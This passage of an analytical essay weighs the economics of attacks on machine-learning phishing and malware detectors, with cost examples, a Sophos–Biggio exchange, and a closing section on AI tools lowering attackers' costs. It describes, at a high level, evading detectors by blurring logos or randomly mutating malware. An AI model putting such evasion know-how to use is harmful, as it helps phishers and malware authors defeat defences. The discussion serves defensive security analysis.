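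Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the antivirus company Sophos, made a similar point in a 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He argued that the attacker also needs a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving a recognizable trace, and that the optimization is not the expensive part. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale, which would force the attacker to rewrite the tool. In the example, a phisher whose program becomes useless after ten pages makes $300 after paying for it, less than the $400 he would have made by blurring logos.

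The evidence also doesn't rule out optimization, because an attacker can optimize without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who picks changes at random, tests them and keeps the best. A gradient shortens this search by showing which changes are promising, but the goal is the same. The fourth team in the phishing contest may have worked in a similar way.

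The rarity of these attacks is thus fairly good evidence against the model's assumption that attackers know the classifier in detail, but much weaker evidence against its assumption that they compare gains with costs. The uninformed author of the 2025 malware counts against the assumption that attackers always choose well, but one unfinished program can't show how common such mistakes are.

Better defences would also change which method is cheapest. If the designer trains her detector on blurred logos until they succeed only 10% of the time, the phisher breaks even on them. The program then pays off from the seventh page instead of the thirteenth. Field data reflect how attackers respond to current defences, so a designer who estimates probabilities from such data has to revise them after she changes the detector.

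Berlin asked why Sophos should prioritize adversarial examples when many more common attacks already got past detection. Battista Biggio, who had helped develop the gradient attack on PDF detectors, replied that studying adversarial examples still helps make attacks harder. Both are right, but about different decisions. A company that can fund only one improvement this year will usually prevent more harm by stopping the tricks it sees every day, while one choosing a detector for the next five years has more reason to ask what attackers will do once those tricks fail.

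### AI tools and the cost of optimizing

AI systems that write and test code could make the optimizing attacker more realistic by lowering his fixed costs. If one cut the price of the phisher's program from $500 to $50, the program would be more profitable than blurring from the second page, even if the detector didn't change. The UK AI Security Institute tests how well AI models carry out hacking tasks, but these tests don't measure how cheaply a model could disguise a phishing page from a classifier or how long the disguise would last. Defenders can also use AI systems to find and block new disguises, so the attacker may gain less than the fall in his costs suggests.
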